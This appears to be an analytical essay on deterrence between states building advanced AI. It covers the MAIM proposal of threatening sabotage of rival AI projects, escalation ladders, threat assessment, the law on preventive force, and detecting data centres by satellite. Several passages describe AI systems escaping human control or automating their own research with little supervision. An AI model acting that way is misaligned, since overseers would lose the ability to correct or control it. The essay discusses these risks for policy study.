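# Attribution and Threat Assessment in Deterrence Between States Developing Advanced AI

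## Deterrence and the three judgements it requires

Deterrence means discouraging another party from doing something by changing what it expects to happen if it does. The best-known case since 1945 is nuclear deterrence. In the last two years, strategists, many of them American, have asked whether one state could similarly deter another from building dangerously capable artificial intelligence. They usually have the United States and China in mind, though most of the reasoning would hold for any two rivals.

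Suppose that state A's satellites detect a very large building under construction in a remote province of state B. It has its own power station and a great deal of cooling equipment, which suggests a computing site. In the same month, a training run fails at one of A's AI companies. The model should have been improving for weeks but has got worse, and the engineers cannot find out why. The cause may be a software bug, a batch of faulty chips, or sabotage by B.

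To respond sensibly, A's leaders need to know what B is building. The site might train a model for B's armed forces or run a chatbot for B's shoppers. Threat assessment is a state's judgement of a rival's capability, intentions and timing. A's leaders also need to know who, if anyone, spoiled the training run. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out a hostile act and which state, if any, is responsible, but here A must first establish whether a hostile act took place. Finally, A's leaders must judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the action they are considering. A private protest requires less evidence than an air strike. A may attack a harmless building if it acts too soon, but it may respond too late if it waits for proof.

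These judgements also bias one another. Analysts who already believe that B is racing to build a dangerous system are more likely to attribute the failed run to sabotage, and once they blame B for it, they will find the building more suspicious.

### How deterrence works

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gains. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used both. For punishment, each kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so whoever struck first could expect to lose its own cities soon afterwards. For denial, each put missiles in hardened silos, so that a surprise attack meant to disarm it would probably leave it armed. The resulting stand-off became known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

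A threat deters only if the other side finds it credible. The state making it needs the means to carry it out and must appear willing to do so even when this would hurt its own interests. It must also assure its rival that holding back will spare it, since a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. People tend to overlook this assurance, and bad intelligence directly undermines it. If a state punishes the wrong country or bombs a harmless site, everyone watching learns that restraint won't protect them.

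States often tie their threats to a red line, an act or level of capability that they say or imply will trigger a response. For NATO members, an armed attack on any one of them is such a line. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, and the missile's path indicates where it came from. Although Cold War leaders had good reason to fear false warnings, they seldom had to work out a missile's purpose.

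### What it takes to train a frontier model

Computing sites are harder to interpret because of how companies make AI systems. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what any AI can do. To train one, developers run an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal values, of which there are often hundreds of billions or more, until it predicts its training data well. They then train it further on tasks with checkable answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Training can take months and requires tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, working together as one machine, with enough electricity to run and cool them. It also requires data (text, code, images and, increasingly, material that other AI systems produce) and researchers with the rare skill of keeping such a run from failing.

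AI companies spend far more on computing than on researchers or data, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Goldman Sachs estimates the big American AI companies' spending on data centres at more than $700 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Governments rarely find sums like that for a technology whose military value is still uncertain. Companies can raise the money because investors expect customers to pay for the results, and they can outbid any civil service for researchers. So private companies do most AI development. The line between companies and the state is less clear in China, where DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

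Private ownership makes A's position harder. A company's plans may differ from its government's, so an outsider looking at a new site has to guess whether the state ordered it, merely tolerates it, or might take it over later. Companies are also easier targets than weapons laboratories. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, given to a US congressional commission on China, described American AI developers as often young firms with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business depends on giving access to their technology on an extreme scale. This helps a rival learn what they are building, and it makes an intrusion a possible explanation whenever something breaks.

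### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper at the centre of the debate, proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD).

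Their reasoning starts from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear forces. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could effectively resist the state that holds it. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure rivals much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics, remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes a dilemma in which the state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can threaten its rivals, or loses control of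 it and endangers every state, including itself.

The potential speed of AI progress makes this urgent. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the most dangerous jump to come from automated AI research, or "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work. American and Chinese models may be only months apart today, but on this view a state that automated its research could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. Such a state might also be the most likely to lose control of its AI, since people would supervise very little of the work.

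The argument also requires that rivals can interfere, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they plainly can. Frontier projects depend on billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing all of these weaknesses would take time, and a company that stopped to do it would fall behind its competitors.

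This leads to the prediction that countries "will forcibly prevent rivals from racing to ASI" (artificial superintelligence), as Delaney puts it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The hope is that a state that expects this will not start the race.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which damages nothing but lets a state learn about a rival's activities and vulnerabilities. The next is covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, which the victim may mistake for ordinary failure. The third is overt cyberattacks on a data centre or its supporting infrastructure, which the victim could hardly mistake for an accident. The fourth is physical strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and the last is wider hostilities between the states.

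Higher rungs require more certainty, because mistakes there do more harm and cannot be undone. An overt attack also warns the rival, while covert sabotage may slow a project down without warning anyone if the victim blames a bug. In the example above, A's leaders cannot tell whether B has sent them a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja rely heavily on such warnings. They argue that where talking has failed, a state can use early escalations to show its rival that the rival has crossed a line and that the state is ready to go further.

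Physical attacks on data centres are no longer hypothetical, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But those were commercial facilities hit during a war, which is quite different from attacking a nuclear-armed state in peacetime to halt its research.

MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, meaning that a state holds back because it expects its project to fail. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and colleagues object that if sabotage only takes away the project, a state loses no more by trying than by giving up, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that presses on. Such a rival has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals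 a good deal about its intentions. That seems right, but slowing a determined rival is a smaller achievement than deterring one. Hendrycks and Khoja add that they do not believe any state would go on whatever the consequences in the face of a robust response. They may be right, but that is a guess about how leaders would behave in a situation none of them has yet faced.

### A description and a policy

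*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM first as a description of the default regime, meaning that the motives and vulnerabilities already exist, whether or not any government endorses the idea. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

The policy is meant to make that default less dangerous. States would spell out how they might escalate, tie their threats to especially risky activities such as automated AI research, and keep discussing where the red lines are. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation. In time they would accept some form of mutual inspection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is campaigning for policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

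These two claims need different support. States could be quite ready to sabotage each other's AI projects without the result being stable, and the stabilising measures could be sensible even if governments turned out to be more timid than the paper predicts.

### Where the parallel with nuclear weapons breaks down

MAD rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before the danger has fully developed. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states disrupt AI projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". They call such disruption pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In stricter military usage, pre-emptive action meets an attack that is about to happen, while preventive action uses force or sabotage against a danger expected later. Disrupting a half-built computing site that might one day train a superintelligence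 is preventive.

A president considering nuclear retaliation has the attack itself as evidence, but a leader considering sabotage of a rival's AI project must rely on predictions that the site will train a certain kind of model, that the model will be as capable as people fear, and that its owner will either misuse it or lose control of it. Because the doctrine depends on what a state "perceives", a government could follow it in good faith and wreck a project that threatened nobody.

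Nuclear missiles stay in their silos as long as deterrence works, whereas states would use the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, at least espionage, more or less constantly. Each state would therefore have to judge which intrusions, and which malfunctions, mattered. MAIM is also less ambitious than MAD, which has lasted for generations. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states reach an arrangement they can verify. Critics object that the scheme lacks clear red lines and that victims may not be able to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence requires neither precise lines nor attribution.

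### The question reaches Washington

By the end of 2025, using force against AI projects had become a position in the American policy debate. A December commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, described proposals ranging from a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "a nuclear deterrent-like policy of military preemption". AGI usually means AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks, a lower standard than superintelligence.

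CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, goes further. It advises the United States to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, and diplomatic channels with China on the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a related series of RAND exercises, "Day After AGI", in which participants work through a national security crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. The exercise CNAS proposes is narrower, since its subject would be the decision to intervene.

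The press took most interest in the bombing option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mocked the idea at length but also quoted passages on milder options. In one of these, a state that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes describing strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

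The recommendation is weak evidence against the claim that MAIM is already the default. A well-connected think tank would have little reason to suggest that Washington determine when it would sabotage a Chinese AI project if Washington had already settled the question. Governments keep such plans secret, so the think tank might not know, but the recommendation suggests that the readiness to act may lag behind the capacity.

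Even a government that had decided to act might struggle to recognise when to do so. CNAS acknowledges that the arrival of AGI could be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case policymakers would have no single event to act on. At an online event in September 2026, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. Stokes compared the task to that of policymakers in the early nuclear period, who had to learn how the weapons worked and then derive policy from the science.

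## What would make a rival's AI programme a threat

To decide what intelligence they need, officials first have to know which facts would make a rival's AI programme dangerous. Four matter most: what its AI systems can do, how far ahead of other countries' systems they are, what their owner intends, and how much time remains before they could do serious harm. State A might know the first but not the second. It could establish that State B will train a formidable model in its new building, for example, without knowing whether A's own companies are about to train a better one.

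### Capability, lead, intention and time

Outsiders usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate substantial parts of research, work alone over long periods, or affect military outcomes. Stokes, writing for CNAS, lists new military capabilities as one of five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The others are faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, loss of control, and political effects that follow from the other four.

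For most of these, the gap between rivals' capabilities matters more than how capable either one is. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that there is no threshold that would give a state supremacy if it got there a week before its rival. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, the United States is unlikely to be able to dominate China, however capable both become.

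A lead in months is hard to interpret because its value depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one could measure capability on a single scale. If capability doubles every year, a state three months ahead has systems about 19% better than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as good.

The gap is much less reassuring when the danger is that people lose control of a system, because the owner's good intentions would not help. Delaney notes that an escaped American superintelligence would be no better for China than American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the allies of a state that handed its research over to AI would have reason for grave concern.

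*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing also gives a state reason to fear its own AI programme. That case assumes that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, so a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the state that built it. The paper adds that a decisive lead would require extremely rapid progress, which is when loss of control is most likely in theory, and that competition encourages developers to go ahead before they have adequate controls. A close race may therefore protect each side from domination by the other while making an escape more likely. A government that takes this danger seriously has to include its own companies in its threat assessment.

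Intentions are harder to assess than machines, partly because they change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. A state's conduct today reveals little about how it would behave once AI had freed it from the pressures that now restrain it. Its aims may also change, because new leaders take office or the prospect of dominance tempts the current ones. A state assessing a rival faces the same obstacles. Even if A knew exactly what B's leaders want this year, it would not know what they will want when the site is running.

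Private ownership makes threats even harder to assess. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power.

Time affects how much the other three matter. Delaney argues that if AI progress suddenly became very fast, China might not notice until too late, while if it were slow, the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate. Progress over months or years would give a rival both a reason and the time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the interval between fully automated research and superintelligence in that range, though their critic David Abecassis thinks it could be days or weeks. Perry World House's *The Artificial General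 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) records a debate among its contributors over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself.

### From a lead to a threat to survival

States often fall behind rivals and survive. To conclude that a rival's AI lead threatens its survival, a state has to believe that the lead will grow, that it cannot copy the leader's systems, that the leader can turn better AI into military power, that this power can overcome nuclear deterrence, and that the leader would use it. If all of this were true, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. Under Patell and Guest's demanding definition, a state with this advantage can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and can keep that position indefinitely.

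Automated AI research is supposed to widen the leader's advantage, and Delaney adds that chips and algorithms still have room for enormous improvement. But followers can automate their research too. jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". AI research also requires experiments on scarce chips, and better software cannot instantly increase the supply. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American companies built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, so an American advantage would have to be decisive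 almost at once. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual progress would let rivals keep pace. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast progress would be, and nobody has yet seen fully automated research run long enough to settle it.

A follower might also steal a model it cannot build itself. Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which suggests that it considers copying feasible. Delaney points out, however, that China has fewer advanced chips, so it might be unable to compete even with the same model. A state with a tenth of its rival's computing power could run roughly a tenth as many copies, which matters a great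 deal if the copies are doing the research.

The leader must then turn its models into power. Stokes argues that this would not happen automatically, because AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that the conversion might sometimes fail. A state with a better missile design still has to build the missile, test it and train crews to use it. Katzke and Futerman expect that other states could keep rough military parity if the gains came mainly from spreading AI through the economy, as with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. Delaney would reply that a state far enough ahead could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI development while it built up its industry.

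Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to dominance. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case in *Foreign Affairs* and on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia very far on matters that Russia considers vital. This holds as long as Russia has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate devastatingly.

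Lalwani describes three ways a state could deny its rival a second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. AI might help with each. For example, it could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects wakes.

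Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. The United States did track Soviet submarines fairly well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Submarines can therefore be vulnerable for a time, but an attacker would need to find every submarine and mobile launcher at once, and by Winter-Levy's account a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. A president would also have to trust that the AI system had missed none.

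This is the strongest of the objections because it would limit even a state with a real and lasting lead, but it does not rule out dominance. Winter-Levy's reasons depend heavily on rivals having time to respond, and Lalwani concedes that a very sudden acceleration in AI capability could change the calculation. Sudden progress would also leave followers less time to catch up or to steal the leader's models. The objections therefore tend to weaken together, and a state that counted them as separate safeguards would overestimate its safety.

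A state that could dominate its rival might still not want to. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly win, from an overwhelming one, with which it would win with negligible losses. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, trying to subdue China might put American cities at some risk and would mean giving up trade with China. The United States could reasonably conclude that subduing China was not worth it, but China's survival would depend on the United States reaching that conclusion.

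### What China wants

The argument is just as uncertain when China is the state that might lead. Stokes, writing for CNAS, uses four interpretations to examine whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. She finds that none is enough alone, and that China's approach may be best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

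Other analysts take firmer positions but disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, contends that local governments began building AGI into their programmes in 2020 and that a national plan of August 2025 included targets linked to it. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, writing for China-US Focus, says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Part of this dispute may come from translation, since the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI.

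Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks that China is both adopting AI and pursuing AGI, rather than choosing between them. China is also investing in several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI that learns from the physical world. This complicates threat assessment, since a rival that watched only the largest language models might miss progress on another route. Chinese companies and officials may also differ in their interest in AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes AGI as a less common topic in China than in the United States, except among some company leaders, such as those of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

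A's officials would judge a vast new computing site differently under each of these readings. If B wants AI for its factories, the site could be an ordinary investment. If B wants AGI, it could be part of a bid for dominance. If B wants both, as CSET suggests of China, B might change the site's purpose without visibly altering the building.

American intentions look no clearer from Beijing. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 2026 Anthropic described the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. The company presumably meant to warn about authoritarian rule, but a Chinese analyst could take the statement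 as evidence that American developers want an advantage China could never reverse.

### Delaney's estimate

Patell and Guest stress that a decisive strategic advantage may be impossible, but that rivals who believe in one might still start a war to prevent it. They also see some room for reassurance, since a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. Reducing a rival's fear somewhat might be enough to prevent an attack.

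Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will accurately describe events, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might resort to sabotage. Delaney sees about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would have fallen or China would no longer be a great power. If China does expect this, Delaney sees about a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. If both of these happen, Delaney sees about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three estimates gives an overall chance of about 25%.

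The multiplication is valid only if each later figure is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. Delaney states the steps in that form but also calls them "largely independent". The calculation does not require independence, which is hard to believe here because China is much more likely to attack if it fears for its survival. Suppose instead that 60% were the overall chance of an attack, and that China would attack only if it had this fear. The chance that China both felt the fear and attacked would then be 60%, not the 42% that Delaney's conditional figure gives, and the final result would rise from 25% to 36%.

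The estimates are rough. Raising each by ten percentage points brings the total to about 39%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 15%. Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17% that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. The second step counts only delays caused by attacks, so the total leaves out the outcome that deterrence is meant to produce, in which the United States holds back and China never has to attack. Delaney recognises that the United States might be deterred from racing but gives no separate figure for that outcome.

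Evidence on Delaney's first step, the fear of American dominance, has been shifting. In May 2025 Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why the American lead had not already destabilised relations with China. *China's AI Strategy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, replied that Chinese policymakers cared far more about putting AI to use soon than about AGI. By November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, was warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on the subject in a Chinese publication of such authority. Some readers may take it as only the journal's own view, and the article did not call for a slowdown. It also concerned loss of control rather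 than American dominance. Still, a leadership that believes AI could improve that quickly has accepted part of the argument for fearing an American lead.

### The law on force before an attack

Katzke and Futerman call a strike on an unfinished superintelligence project "preemptive", but in the stricter usage it would be "preventive", a distinction that matters in both law and strategy. The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must wait until it is attacked. Many accept preemptive force against an imminent attack, but few accept preventive force against a danger that might develop later.

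The usual starting point is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The modern tests are imminence, necessity and proportionality. Imminence means that the attack is about to happen, though the American and British governments also consider how probable and severe it would be and whether the victim would have a later chance to stop it. Necessity means that no peaceful measure could reasonably be expected to work, and proportionality means that the state uses no more force than it needs to avert or end the attack.

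Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is probably the closest precedent for striking a half-built AI site. Israel said it acted in self-defence, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that a threat of sabotage can be a proportionate response. Rehman and colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that the saboteur is only defending a balance of power. Their argument has some moral force but is weak as law, because building a powerful system is not an armed attack. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice found that no rule limits a state's armaments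 unless that state has accepted it. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had already rejected, in 1625, the idea that a neighbour's growing strength justifies war.

The claim is also weak on imminence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years to pass between automated research and superintelligence, and the owner would still have to build weapons and decide to use them. Their best reply is that waiting would mean losing the last chance to act, which the broader view of imminence takes into account. But that view still requires good evidence that someone intends to attack. A would have a much better case if B announced that it would use its AI to disarm A, and began preparing to do so, than if B had merely started a large training run.

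Necessity would require A to try protest, negotiation and perhaps an offer of mutual limits first. The gradual escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend fits this fairly well if it starts with talks. It also helps with proportionality, since disrupting one training run is easier to defend than bombing a power station that a city depends on. But even sabotage that falls short of force may violate the other state's sovereignty, and if A acts covertly, it cannot justify itself publicly.

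Loss of control is the weakest ground for self-defence, because the danger would come from an accident. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent peril. Its drafters at the UN's International Law Commission discussed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked oil tanker that Britain bombed in 1967 to limit pollution of its coast. But bombing a wreck is very different from attacking another state's territory, and the prevailing view is that the plea cannot excuse unlawful force.

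Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as governments come to understand the stakes, much as nuclear deterrence came to seem normal after 1945. That could happen, since customary law follows what states do and accept. But a rule permitting attacks on whichever state was closest to superintelligence would apply to every state, so while the United States leads, it would give China and Russia a legal argument for attacking American data centres.

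## What can be seen from outside: chips, power and buildings

Before A's leaders argue about B's intentions, they need to know whether the building in the remote province holds a large AI cluster. If B lets nobody in, A's analysts must rely on indicators, which are observable signs of a hidden activity. The physical indicators are the buildings, the heat they give off, their electricity supply, the chips that B buys or makes, and the people who build and staff the site. Other industries produce similar signs, and most are weaker at smaller sites.

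### A site with 100,000 chips

Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used to train frontier models in 2023 and 2024. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts (MW). Other server components, networking and cooling can double this. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total at about 150 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows 10 MW for every 10,000 chips, or 100 MW in total. A reasonable middle figure is 130 MW.

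That is a lot of electricity, but other industries use as much. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a constant 130 MW would supply a smelter producing about 80,000 tonnes a year, which is small for that industry. Some American cryptocurrency mines have a capacity of up to 500 MW, according to government figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A grid operator would notice a new customer of this size but might already have several like it.

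The site would also show up in satellite images. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, so 100,000 might fill 20,000, or nearly three football pitches. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, examined a Google building in Nebraska whose seven cooling towers can remove about 210 MW of heat. At that rate, B would need about five towers. The chip purchase, however, would be easy to miss in the totals, because it would make up only about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips.

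In September 2024 this site would have been the largest AI site in the world. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since then. The current leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has more than ten times as much as this one, so a site that would have alarmed an analyst two years ago could now be an ordinary commercial investment.

### Satellite images

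Most satellite images are daylight photographs of exteriors, and cloud can spoil them. An analyst can learn more from an image when each pixel covers less ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what is visible at each resolution. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-metre pixels, are good enough to follow large construction work. With 50-centimetre pixels, an analyst can pick out substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling towers, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers usually require pixels under 30 centimetres. A warehouse may have the same pale, flat roof as a data centre, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges where a data centre has cooling equipment and generators.

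FAS used such images to check a builder's claims about a large data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that workers had not yet finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures". Still, a government that relied on such announcements could easily overestimate a rival's progress by months.

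Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs weaken as a facility shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with a similar power draw or cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
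| 100 | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller facilities are much harder to detect. The threshold is based on a single test, in which an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer detected every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

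FAS is less hopeful and doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. The disagreement probably comes from the difference between recognising a data centre in a picture and searching a country the size of China for one. Epoch AI's researchers usually begin with a news report, a company announcement or an earlier database. For example, they found a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi after the *New York Times* reported roughly where they were. They have also come across Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while searching for one of Meta's.

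### From rooftop fans to computing power

Once analysts have found a site, its cooling equipment helps them estimate how much computing it can do. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. This indicates how much power the computers can use. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the performance of each chip gives the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

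Errors can enter at every step. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling-based estimate of a site's power with another estimate, the cooling-based figure was between 77% and 118% of the other. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. The researchers once treated air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, which was implausibly high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

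Outsiders have used this method to build a fairly detailed picture of one large Chinese site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia with nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The buildings in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment, and three of them seem to be running. Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimate that the site now has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

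Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the directory entry for the site, also assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty. That figure comes from a reported occupancy rate for the district rather than from photographs of the roof, which can't show whether racks are empty.

The amount of computing power a site gets from its electricity depends heavily on the type of chip. The operating buildings at Horinger supply about 170 MW to their computers, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. A 130 MW site full of Huawei chips would have only about half the computing power of the same site full of H100s. If A's analysts guessed the wrong supplier, their estimate of computing power could be wrong by a factor of two even if they measured the building perfectly.

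In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was about 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of what the survey misses is presumably uncatalogued rather than hidden. Its researchers prioritize large sites, so they miss many below 100 MW, and they know most about the United States, where local governments often publish building permits.

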